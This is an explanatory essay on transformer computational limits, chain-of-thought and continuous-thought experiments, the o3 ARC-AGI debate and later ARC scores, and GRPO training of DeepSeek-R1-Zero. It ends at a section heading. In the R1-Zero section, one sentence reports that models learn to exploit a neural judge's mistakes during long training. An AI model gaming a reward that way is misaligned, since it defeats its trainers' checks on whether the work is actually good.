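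In late November Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, a counterpart of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), another of his posts on Computational Complexity, Fortnow explains that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes, and he thinks P versus NP remains far out of reach. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". Even that proof would not by itself settle the question about cups, since TC⁰ and NC¹ both lie inside P.

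The same weeks also gave a reason not to rely too much on what experts believe. Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that ω, the exponent in the time needed to multiply large matrices, was 2, but OpenAI proved that it is 9/4. This exponent matters for one of Merrill and Sabharwal's limits. A transformer with linearly many steps cannot parse every context-free language, a family that includes simplified programming languages, unless parsing can be done in about n² time. The fastest known parsing method takes time n^ω, so it will always need about n^2.25.

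For transformers with a fixed number of bits, however, the gain can be proved without a conjecture. Real networks calculate with 16- or 32-bit numbers, so Li and colleagues studied transformers that round every result to a fixed number of bits. Without written steps, such a transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without MAJORITY gates. Following five cups is proven to lie outside AC⁰, but the transformer can do it with a linear number of written tokens. The drawback of this model is that it makes transformers look very weak. Without written steps, one could not tell whether a long enough list contained more ones than zeros.

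### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

Merrill and Sabharwal's results concern only what a transformer can express. If no weights can solve a problem in one pass, training cannot find any, but even when suitable weights exist, training may not find them.

Li and colleagues checked some cases by training transformers of different depths on large amounts of artificial data. Three of the tasks, composing permutations, squaring a number repeatedly and working out the output of a circuit, seem to need long chains of dependent operations. Without written steps, the networks failed at these tasks or needed many layers, but with steps they succeeded once they had more than a few layers. A fourth task, modular addition, is easy to do in parallel, and one layer can be enough for adding modulo 2 even without steps. These results fit the theory well. But the networks learned each task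 from examples made for it, which is much easier than learning from ordinary text a general habit of working things out.

Real models also limit the length of their input, and Kolaitis and Sengupta mention 256,000 tokens as a typical limit. For inputs up to any fixed length, a constant-depth circuit could in principle contain a table of all the answers, though it would be impossibly large. The 60-layer network in the cup example could have weights that handle every series of swaps short enough to fit in its input. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, the theorems show that each set of weights fails beyond some length when the model answers at once, but not that any particular model must fail at 1,000 swaps.

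This makes them a poor explanation of most of the gains in 2022. The kiwi problem takes three small calculations, and dozens of layers are enough for that. The coin problem is an even clearer case, because whether a coin is still heads up depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even, which is addition modulo 2 and lies inside TC⁰. PaLM-2's errors after four possible flips therefore came from its weights, not from the limits of its architecture. On such problems, writing probably helps because the training texts contain many small calculations and few long ones without written steps, so the weights are good at the small ones.

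The theorems matter more for long chains of thought, which can contain thousands of steps that each depend on earlier ones. But a polynomial number of tokens can still be far too many, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large transformer that many times is probably impractical.

### Dots in place of steps

If written steps help only because they carry intermediate results, replacing them with meaningless symbols should remove the benefit. Dots in place of the steps did not help LaMDA, but LaMDA had not learned to use dots.

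In 2024 Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman of New York University trained small transformers to use strings of dots in place of a readable chain of thought. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the dots let the networks solve two artificial problems that they could not solve when they answered immediately. One was to find out whether any three items in a list add up to zero. The networks learned to use the dots only with difficulty, and needed training examples designed for the purpose.

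Dots let a network do more operations in parallel. A list of 12 numbers, for example, contains 220 sets of three. A network that answers at once has only about a dozen positions in which to check them, but with 220 dots it could check one set at each dot and then combine the results. Dots can't lengthen the chain of dependent operations, though, because they carry no result from the top of the stack back to the bottom. They are the same for every question, so a program could append them all before running the network.

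An input followed by dots is just a longer input, so as long as the number of dots stays below some fixed power of n, the network can still solve only problems in TC⁰. If the usual conjecture is right, adding dots within that limit would not let it follow five cups through arbitrarily long sequences of swaps. The experiment therefore separates two benefits of extra tokens. More positions allow more parallel work, even if the tokens mean nothing, but only tokens that depend on earlier results can extend the chain of sequential steps. So a gain from extra tokens does not prove that a model is working step by step.

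### Passing vectors instead of words

A model could also extend the chain without writing anything readable, by passing vectors instead of tokens from one run to the next. A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most about 17 bits, whereas a vector of 5,000 16-bit numbers has room for 80,000 bits. *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) describes two designs that keep the information in vectors.

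In the first, Coconut, the vector from the last layer becomes the input at the next position without being converted to a word. This vector, called a continuous thought, could in principle represent several possible next steps at once because it is not limited to one word. The other design is the looped model, which passes its vectors through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token. Ouro is a leading example. Both designs keep ordinary transformer layers but add connections between them that a standard transformer lacks, so the architecture does change.

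The reasoning behind the theorems also applies to Coconut's vectors, which can lengthen the chain just as written tokens can. What a looped model can compute depends on how many times it loops. A network that always loops four times is as deep as a stack four times as tall, but that depth is still constant, so the network remains within TC⁰. If a looped network used the pairwise method to follow five cups through any number of swaps, its number of loops would have to grow at least as fast as log n.

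Reinforcement learning has not yet improved models with this wider channel as it has improved models that reason in words. Kshirsagar reports that Ouro's developers found no significant gain from RLVR, which they attributed to the model's already high scores and the difficulty of training a network of variable depth. A separate group applied a common method, GRPO, to a Coconut-style model and also found no improvement. GRPO has a model make several attempts at a problem and makes the tokens of the better attempts more likely, but continuous thoughts have no intermediate tokens whose probability it could raise.

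Kshirsagar's own experiment tests the same model at chess before and after reinforcement learning. He trained Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion weights, on 12,002 positions with written explanations in five parts. He then replaced the parts one at a time, each with two continuous thoughts. The model chose a legal move in 48 of 100 test positions with two parts replaced, but in only 19 with three, so he went back to the version with two. Reinforcement learning, which gave no credit for illegal moves, raised that version's score from 48 to 61.

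The model's chess did not improve during training. At every stage, it found the best move in 9 or 10 positions out of 100, about as often as random legal moves would. False claims of checkmate did become rarer, falling from 19 before reinforcement learning to none afterwards, although a larger test found five in 1,000 positions.

To find out whether the model used its continuous thoughts, Kshirsagar replaced them with other things and counted the legal moves again, on the same 100 positions:

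| In place of the four thoughts | Legal moves before reinforcement learning (%) | Legal moves afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48 | 58 |
| One fixed vector for every board | 48 | 58 |
| Random vectors of the usual size | 48 | 60 |
| Nothing, with the positions removed | 44 | 57 |
| Padding tokens | 39 | 53 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 |

The 58% in the top row and the 61% from the main test come from the same weights, and small differences in rounding account for the gap. On 1,000 positions, the trained model scored 56.7%. A percentage near 50 from 100 positions has a standard error of about five points, so the gain in legal moves is likely but not certain.

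The content of the thoughts made no measurable difference, before or after training. The model played just as many legal moves when Kshirsagar replaced its thoughts with a fixed vector, which carries no information about the board. The thoughts behaved much like the dots in the earlier experiment and may have been even less useful, since the model lost little when he removed them altogether. He concludes that the improvement lies in the weights and not in anything the model works out in its thoughts. A variant of the training that let the reward act on the thoughts directly did no better, starting at 44% legal moves and ending at 50%.

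That conclusion fits this model, but the experiment is a weak test of continuous thoughts in general. The model still wrote three of the five parts of each explanation in words before it gave its move, and those words may have been enough for the task. Finding a legal move also does not obviously require a long chain of dependent steps. The cup problem would be a better test, because a model that solved it for long series of swaps without writing would have to use either its continuous thoughts or very many layers.

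These results come from only a few groups and may not hold up, but so far they suggest that feedback from one run to the next matters more than a new architecture. Written tokens already provide that feedback, and reinforcement learning can reward them.

### The same network with a tape

Computer scientists have long studied a similar pair of machines. A Turing machine consists of a finite set of rules and a tape. Without the tape, a machine with the same rules can only read its input once, and its only memory is which of a fixed number of states it is in. It cannot check whether brackets nested to any depth are balanced, while a Turing machine can. Textbooks treat the two as different kinds of machine even when their rules are identical.

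In Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, the weights serve as a Turing machine's rules and the text as its tape. By the textbook standard, a network with enough room to write is therefore a different machine from the same network without it. This is proved for transformers with a fixed number of bits. For transformers whose precision grows, it depends on TC⁰ being smaller than NC¹ or one of the larger classes. The extra computing power comes from the token-by-token process that Sanfilippo described as unchanged.

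This change in the running system predates 2022, since GPT-3 already produced text in a loop in 2020. Testers who asked it for an immediate answer were examining a weaker system than those who let it write at length, though its weights made little use of the text it had written.

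## OpenAI's o3 and whether it was still a language model

In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 solved most of the puzzles in a set that François Chollet had designed so that memorised answers would not help. Chollet concluded that o3 worked differently from earlier language models. Researchers who trained similar models replied that it was an ordinary language model trained with more reinforcement learning.

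### Puzzles that resist memory

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to find the rule, apply it to a new grid and get every cell right, a kind of problem that *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024) calls concept induction. Language models receive the colours as digits. In this made-up example, which is much smaller than most real puzzles, slashes separate the rows and 0 is an empty cell:

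| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0 0 3 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 3 / 0 0 3 / 0 0 3 |
| Example 2 | 0 0 0 / 7 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 7 0 0 / 7 0 0 |
| Test | 0 4 0 / 0 0 8 / 0 0 0 | ? |

Each coloured cell extends down to the bottom edge, so the answer is 0 4 0 / 0 4 8 / 0 4 8. Neither example has two coloured cells, but most people would apply the rule to both cells without hesitation.

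Chollet introduced the puzzles in 2019 in his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. The paper defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" (quoted in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*, 2024), meaning how little experience a system needs to become good at something new. A model trained on most of the internet can be skilled at many things without learning quickly. Chollet therefore gave each puzzle its own rule and tried to require only knowledge close to what people are born with.

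For five years, language models' results on ARC-AGI fitted Chollet's low opinion of them. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although simple programs that tried combinations of operations had reached as much as 50%. Chollet (2024), in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, explains the failure by comparing a language model to a store of millions of small programs. A prompt makes the model fetch and run the program that fits best. On this account, the model can do anything it has a program for but cannot combine several into a new one when a puzzle requires it.

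### The December test

Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation tested the o3 preview on 100 unpublished puzzles. At OpenAI's direction, it ran the model twice, and o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. At the prices that ARC Prize later applied, the two runs cost about $26 and $4,560 per puzzle. Paying a person to solve one costs roughly $5.

The table compares these scores with those of other models. The token counts come from ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025). R1-Zero and R1 are reasoning models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that published their weights.

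| Model | Score on ARC-AGI-1 (%) | Average tokens per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | – |
| R1-Zero | 14 | 11,000 |
| R1 | 15.8 | 6,000 |
| o1, low setting | 20.5 | 7,000 |
| o1, medium setting | 31 | 13,000 |
| o1, high setting | 35 | 22,000 |
| o3 preview, 6 samples | 75.7 | 335,000 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5 | 57 million |

OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles. The rules allowed this, since the set exists for training and the test puzzles are different. But the GPT models in the comparison may not have had the same training, and ARC Prize had no version of o3 without it to test. Rhythm Garg, who worked on o3, wrote that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of its training data and that OpenAI had not tuned the final model for them. This makes it less likely that training on the puzzles explains most of the gain, but nobody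 outside OpenAI could measure its effect.

Some of o3's gain may also have come from reading the grids better. Mike Bober-Irizar pointed out that language models did far worse on large grids than on small ones, though people find the size unimportant. When he and his colleagues enlarged the puzzles without changing the solutions, o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1, solved 80% fewer of them. Most puzzles have between about 500 and 2,000 cells, and in his view o3 was the first model to handle grids of that size reliably. If he is right, some earlier models may have been able to find the rules but lost track of the cells, so their near-zero scores understated their reasoning ability.

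### A search, or one long chain

Chollet thought the change was much larger. He wrote that the improvement over the GPT series "proves that architecture is everything", and that more computing power would not have brought GPT-4 to the same level. He guessed that o3 searches for a solution as it answers. It would write several possible beginnings, have a second model score them, drop the weak ones and continue the promising ones, going back when an approach failed. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero uses a similar method, Monte Carlo tree search, to explore moves. o3 would search through chains of thought, which Chollet regarded as programs written in ordinary language.

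He said this was speculation. He supported it with the score and the enormous number of tokens, which he took as a sign that the search had to explore many paths.

On the day of the announcement, Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote that o1 was "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning (the quotation marks are his), and that o3 came from scaling up that training further. Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, took the same view that day. He called the idea of a tree search misguided but understandable, and saw no evidence for it beyond hearsay. Since o3 followed o1 by only about three months, he thought the simplest explanation was the same architecture and the same kind of training on a larger scale, perhaps with a bigger base model.

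Lambert had earlier made the same mistake as Chollet, if it was a mistake. When o1 appeared, he guessed that a checker scored its reasoning at every step. He argued against that guess in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024), a few weeks before the o3 results. A model tries many solutions during reinforcement learning and can learn from them to notice errors and change direction within a single chain. His own group had run such training for unusually long, and their model began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in one chain. A reader who sees a model abandon one approach for another may think a program is steering it between branches, when the model is only writing the next token. Lambert later added, in a reply to a reader, that several OpenAI employees had approved of his change of mind.

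The token counts weaken Chollet's main clue. On the 100 unpublished puzzles, o3 wrote 33.5 million tokens with six samples and 5.7 billion with 1,024:

33.5 million / (100 × 6) ≈ 56,000

5.7 billion / (100 × 1,024) ≈ 56,000

Attempts were equally long at both settings, so the tens of millions of tokens per puzzle came from making 1,024 separate attempts. Each attempt was about two and a half times as long as o1's output at its high setting, and one chain can easily be that long. On the 400 public puzzles, however, attempts averaged about 46,000 tokens at the cheaper setting and 23,000 at the expensive one. Nobody has explained that difference, but it doesn't support the idea that the extra money paid for a deeper search within each attempt.

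One answer still had to be chosen from the attempts. Lambert thought a program probably picked the most common one, as reports said it did in o1 pro, a more expensive version of o1. Such a vote can help a great deal, and it doesn't need a second model to judge the answers. Suppose a model produces the right grid in 30% of its attempts, one particular wrong grid in 20%, and a different wrong grid each time in the rest. The right grid comes up more often than the recurring wrong grid only about 53% of the time with six attempts, but practically always with 1,024. Wang and Zhou used the same kind of vote over ten answers from PaLM-2 without treating it as a new sort of system.

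OpenAI did not disclose how it combined the samples, so the vote was also a guess, though one that assumed less. The token counts also don't rule out some search within each sample's 56,000 tokens. Outsiders knew the scores and the numbers of samples and tokens. They also had McAleese's statement about the training, which is good evidence because he worked at OpenAI, but he gave no details of how the company had set up the ARC test.

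### What later tests added

A month later, DeepSeek released R1-Zero and R1, which outsiders could examine. Both write one chain of thought in the usual way, with no search, and they scored about three times as high as GPT-4o and close to o1 at its low setting. So reinforcement learning on an ordinary language model could produce much of what had seemed new in o1, but this didn't show how o3 had reached 75.7%. In his analysis of the DeepSeek models, Mike Knoop, ARC Prize's other co-founder, still listed the o3 preview under "search + sampling", and he still presented this as speculation.

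The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the preview, so it could not settle the matter. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% at the low setting and 53% at the medium one on the same kind of unpublished puzzles. OpenAI said that it had not trained this version directly on ARC puzzles, had tuned it for chat and other products, and did not offer as much computation as the preview had used. With so many differences, nobody can say how much each contributed to the drop from the preview's 75.7%. At the high setting, the model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles before the test ended, so ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard.

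Even 53% was well above the roughly 30% at which most models with a single chain of thought had levelled off. ARC Prize suggested that o3 might use a more advanced sampling method, but called this speculative without information about the model's design. By then, ARC Prize had found no evidence of an evaluator model in its own tests.

A result from before o3 also counted against Chollet's claim. According to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*, Jeremy Berman had reached 53% by combining Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a code interpreter and a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidate solutions and varies them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not a reasoning model, and Berman changed the system around it without changing its weights. Chollet was probably right that a larger GPT-4 answering in the usual way would have done poorly, but a language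 model of that generation could already solve about half the puzzles when a program made it try repeatedly.

The evidence points to changes in both o3's weights and how it was run. OpenAI changed the weights through reinforcement learning, and the test used long chains of thought and many samples. If "architecture" means the design of the network, the score did not show whether that had changed. Chollet may have meant the whole method of building and running the system. In that sense he was right that something other than size had changed, and this would be true even if o3 did not use search.

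### What the sceptics had said before

Sanfilippo charged that people who had written off language models avoided admitting they were wrong by calling the successful ones something else. This can happen. If a critic claims that no language model can solve a puzzle, but doesn't count any model that solves it as a language model, no result could prove the claim wrong. Reclassifying a system is reasonable when the critic said earlier what feature would make a system different, and there is evidence besides the score that the new system has it.

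Chollet passes the first part of this test. Before o3, he had argued that the best path to general intelligence was a search through programs guided by a neural network. His report on o3 also listed two ways the model fell short of that idea. Its "programs" were in ordinary language, so nothing could run them and check the result, and he believed that it depended on chains of thought labelled by human experts. He fails the second part because he inferred the search largely from the score. Arguing that language models cannot adapt to new puzzles, and that o3 must therefore have gained some other mechanism, comes close to making the original claim impossible to refute.

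Still, Chollet was openly surprised. "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3," he wrote. He had already treated reasoning models as something new before one scored well. When o1-preview came out three months earlier and scored only 21%, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) described it as "specially trained to emulate reasoning" and asked whether it was a new paradigm. He also didn't change his mind afterwards about what a high score would mean. Noam Brown of OpenAI, who thought people were making too much of the result, wrote that Chollet and Knoop had always been clear that beating the puzzles would not imply general intelligence.

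Subbarao Kambhampati's position was less settled. Early in 2024 he and his colleagues had proposed pairing a language model, which suggests plans, with separate programs that check them. This set a clear standard for what would count as a different system, and o1 did not obviously meet it, since nobody outside OpenAI knew of any checker running when it answered. They still called o1 fundamentally different, based on their planning results and a guess about its training. But they published its successes together with its failures on longer puzzles, which left o1 open to criticism and their old claim open to testing despite the new label. By 2025 Kambhampati was discussing the two kinds of model together. He wrote, in a message quoted in Marcus's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, that "LLMs/LRMs" (LRMs are large reasoning models) do not reliably learn any single underlying algorithm but may still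 be useful.

The charge does not fit Gary Marcus, who has argued since 1998 that neural networks do well on problems like those in their training data and break down on others. He counted reasoning models as language models and applied the same argument to them, citing tests by Apple in which they failed at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, once it had eight discs. He too had named an alternative, which was to combine neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of ordinary programs. The weak point in his argument is that companies do not publish their training data, so when a model succeeds on a new problem, a critic can always suppose that the data contained something similar.

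Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had described his alternative in the most detail. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a system that learns a model of the world, predicts the results of possible actions and looks for the actions with the lowest expected cost. On Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2024, he objected that a language model uses the same amount of computation on each token however hard the question is. A year later, at a conference held by the chip company Nvidia, he said that reasoning should happen in an abstract space, not in tokens. A model that reasons by writing more tokens still doesn't meet that requirement, so he could maintain this objection without redefining his terms. His objection about computation applies less well to reasoning models, because they can write 100 tokens for an easy question and 50,000 for a hard one.

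The sceptics have a better defence than o3's supposed search. They could say that their claim was about language models that answer in one go, and that those models lacked long written reasoning. The theory supports the distinction, since a transformer that writes enough steps can probably solve problems that no transformer can solve in a single pass. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* makes a similar distinction, separating "Base LLMs", which answer in a single shot without extended reasoning, from "Reasoning Systems".

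This defence works only for people who limited their claims in that way at the time. By 2024 step-by-step prompting was two years old, and GPT-4o often wrote out steps without a special prompt. Chollet's phrase "single-generation LLMs" comes from the report on o3, written after the result. His earlier view, that these models can only fetch and apply what they have stored, was a claim about language models in general. R1 counts against that view because it is one language model writing one chain, and it solved three times as many of his puzzles as GPT-4o.

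None of the four seems to have lied. Sanfilippo's complaint applies most strongly to Chollet's inference of a mechanism from a score.

### The scores in late 2026

Newer models have nearly solved ARC-AGI-1. In August 2026 Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion weights, scored 87.5%, a result the o3 preview had needed 1,024 samples per puzzle to reach. ARC Prize has added two harder tests. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format with more complicated rules, and the released o3 scored under 3% on it. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and the goal. A score of 100% means finishing every level in no more actions than a typical person needs.

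The first three columns below come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The last column comes from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and gives scores under ARC Prize's standard setup, which is the same for all companies.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC-AGI-3, best listed (%) | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100 | 70.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 | 81.2 |
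| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5 | 91.3 | 97.5 | 49.8 |

The gap between the last two columns depends largely on what the model can keep from one move to the next. Under the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes. The other setup, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the record when it grows too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two setups at the same level of effort. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with notes alone and 98.6% with the adapter. At low effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%.

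OpenAI had drawn attention to this in July, when its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.78% in ARC Prize's test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the score tripled once the model could keep its reasoning and condense its history. Chollet largely accepted the point. He told The Decoder that general settings available to every customer are fair, but that software built for the benchmark is not. By that rule he would exclude Schema, a program that makes a model write each game's rules as code, test the code against what has happened so far and use it to plan. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, used Schema to bring two Claude models to 99% on the published games without changing their weights.

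Schema and the system in Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) are both close to what Chollet had once imagined inside o3, except that they run their programs and can check whether they are wrong. In Frieder's system, several copies of an open language model write and test programs for each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and another agent revises their answers. It scored 87.22% running on four modest graphics processors. Its design is public, and "language model" clearly refers to one component of a larger system. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices rather than any single one.

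Competition entries have improved just as sharply. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85%, with the best scoring 91.25%.

People who think critics underrated language models can point to GPT-5.6 Sol, whose first score on ARC-AGI-3 was low partly because the test discarded its reasoning. But the rest of the rise in scores came with new models. Under the standard setup, the best score rose from 0.51% in March to 81.2% by early December, so by that measure the models themselves had become far better at the games. ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities" but says it is not claiming general intelligence, since the games are small and have fixed rules and goals.

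Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will require new ideas instead of new combinations of known ones. In 2024 Chollet wrote that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can make tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. A test of invention may be hard for ordinary people too. If so, a low score on it would not show, by Chollet's standard, that the models lack general intelligence.

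## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the next-token objective

OpenAI never published how it trained o1 or o3, so both sides of the argument over those models had to guess. DeepSeek released R1-Zero in January 2025 and described its training in detail. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company took a base model and trained it further with reinforcement learning alone. The architecture and the loop that writes one token at a time stayed the same. Only the training objective changed, so R1-Zero is a good test of Sanfilippo's claim that the next-token target is still the same.

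### Two objectives

The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text, mostly web pages and e-books. For a text of T tokens, this first stage, called pretraining, lowers the loss

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum (before dividing by T), and one with a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.11. DeepSeek also had the network predict tokens further ahead, which the formula leaves out.

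For the second stage, DeepSeek used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method its researchers had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of G answers, o₁ to o_G, to a question q, and a program gives each answer a reward rᵢ. Training raises

J = (1/G) · Σ [ min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ ) − βDᵢ ]

averaged over many questions, with

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

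ρᵢ = p(oᵢ | q) / p_old(oᵢ | q)

The advantage, Aᵢ, is positive for answers that scored above the group's average and negative for those that scored below it. Earlier methods usually trained a second network, often as large as the model itself, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which takes much less computation.

The ratio ρᵢ is the probability the current weights give an answer, divided by the probability the weights gave it when the model wrote it. DeepSeek had the model write 8,192 answers at a time and used them for 16 updates, so the weights had changed by the later updates. The clip function limits how far an update can push an answer's probability up or down from its original value. The last term, Dᵢ, penalizes the model for moving away from a reference copy. DeepSeek gave this penalty a small coefficient, β = 0.001, and replaced the reference copy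 with the latest model every 400 updates, so the penalty didn't hold R1-Zero close to the original base model for long.

### One update

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the kiwi problem, whose answer is 190. In the first three, it immediately states a wrong number. In the fourth, it writes out the steps and reaches 190. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the group's mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43.

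| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "102" | 0 | −0.58 |
| "146" | 0 | −0.58 |
| "160" | 0 | −0.58 |
| Steps, then "190" | 1 | +1.73 |

At the first update, the weights are still the ones that wrote the answers. Every ratio is therefore 1, and clipping has no effect. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, derive what the update does in this case. Without the constants and the small penalty, the two objectives move the weights in these directions:

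Pretraining: Σ ∇ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

GRPO: Σᵢ Aᵢ · Σ ∇ log p(oᵢ,ₜ | q, oᵢ,₁, …, oᵢ,ₜ₋₁)

The symbol ∇ means the change in the weights that most quickly raises the quantity after it. Both formulas use the probability of each next token. GRPO also multiplies each token's term by the advantage of the whole answer that contains it.

Suppose the model's first token must either begin written steps (probability 25%) or state a number (75%). With a step size large enough to make the change visible, training on the four attempts in the table raises the probability of writing steps from 25% to 34%. In pretraining with the same step size, the change depends only on the text. A web page that works through the problem would raise the probability from 25% to 41%, while a page that just states a number would lower it to 21%, whether the number was right or wrong.

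GRPO gives equal credit to every token in the successful attempt, including any that contributed nothing. The model also learns from a question only when the attempts earn different rewards. If all four had been wrong, every reward would have equalled the mean, and no token would have received credit or blame.

### What "the same next-token target" gets right

| | Pretraining | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
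| What the network outputs | A probability for every possible next token | The same |
| Source of the text | Existing documents | The model's own attempts |
| When a token in the text becomes likelier | Always | When its answer scored above the group's average |
| When a token in the text becomes less likely | Never directly | When its answer scored below the average |
| Does later text affect the verdict on a token? | No | Yes, because the reward depends on the final answer |

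Sanfilippo is right about the first row, and the arithmetic behind the updates is also much the same. In *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, McGoldrick (2026) writes pretraining and RLVR as short programs that contain the same instruction to make a token more likely. Pretraining applies it to the token that came next in a document, while RLVR applies it to tokens from an attempt that earned a reward.

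If "target" means what training pushes the model towards, then the target changed, because predicting text and maximising the reward for correct answers can agree only where the text is already right. Suppose people online answer a question wrongly 60% of the time. A perfect predictor of that text would give the wrong answer a probability of 60%, but a model that maximises the reward would never give it.

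Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, make the best case that the change was smaller than it sounds. In most reinforcement learning, an action changes the agent's surroundings, and the algorithm must determine which actions contributed to a later success. In R1-Zero's training, each action only adds a token to the text, and GRPO spreads the credit evenly across the tokens. Samineni and colleagues argue that the whole answer is therefore a single choice. They simplify GRPO's formula by dropping the penalty and assuming that clipping has no effect. The result closely resembles a simpler method: the model writes answers, a program sorts them into right and wrong, and ordinary next-token training makes the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. In their tests on GSM8K and the number game Countdown, this method did about as well as GRPO.

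Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, three of this paper's five authors, had called o1 "fundamentally different in nature". The two positions are compatible, since a simple training method can produce a model that behaves very differently. But the paper makes it harder to believe that reinforcement learning gave reasoning models a kind of learning that ordinary training lacks.

But this doesn't show that the target stayed the same, because pretraining does not sort answers into right and wrong. GRPO is also a better algorithm than "in name only" suggests. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proved that, in the limit, GRPO performs as well as an idealised version that is given a measure of how good the current model is at every stage of training.

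### R1-Zero's training and scores

DeepSeek used two rewards with equal weight. One rewarded a correct answer, which a program checked by comparing it with a reference solution in mathematics or by running tests on code. The other rewarded putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. Nothing judged the reasoning itself. Guo and colleagues avoided using another neural network as a judge because models learn to exploit such a judge's mistakes during long training. They also skipped the usual training on example solutions because they suspected that human examples would limit what the model tried.

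For each update, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, which came to about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 updates. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary schools, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 86.7%. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55% early in training to about 90%.

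DeepSeek had also trained the same base into an ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3, first on example answers and then with reinforcement learning. The table compares DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 (%) | R1-Zero (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 77.9 |
| CNMO 2024, a Chinese mathematics olympiad | 43.2 | 88.1 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 59.1 | 75.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming problems | 36.2 | 50.0 |
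| IFEval, following instructions about format | 86.1 | 46.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, general requests judged by a model | 70.0 | 24.7 |

R1-Zero was far better at problems whose answers a program could check, and much worse at following instructions and writing replies that a judge liked, as one would expect from its rewards. DeepSeek later added training in both weak areas to make R1, which scored 83.3% on IFEval and kept most of the gains in mathematics.

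Memorised solutions cannot explain the 88.1% score on the olympiad, because the competition took place after DeepSeek had finished collecting the base model's training text. The AIME problems, however, could have been in that text, and Guo and colleagues admit that their filter would have missed reworded copies.

With the same architecture and no search, the improvement came from the new weights and the longer text they produced.

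### The "aha moment"

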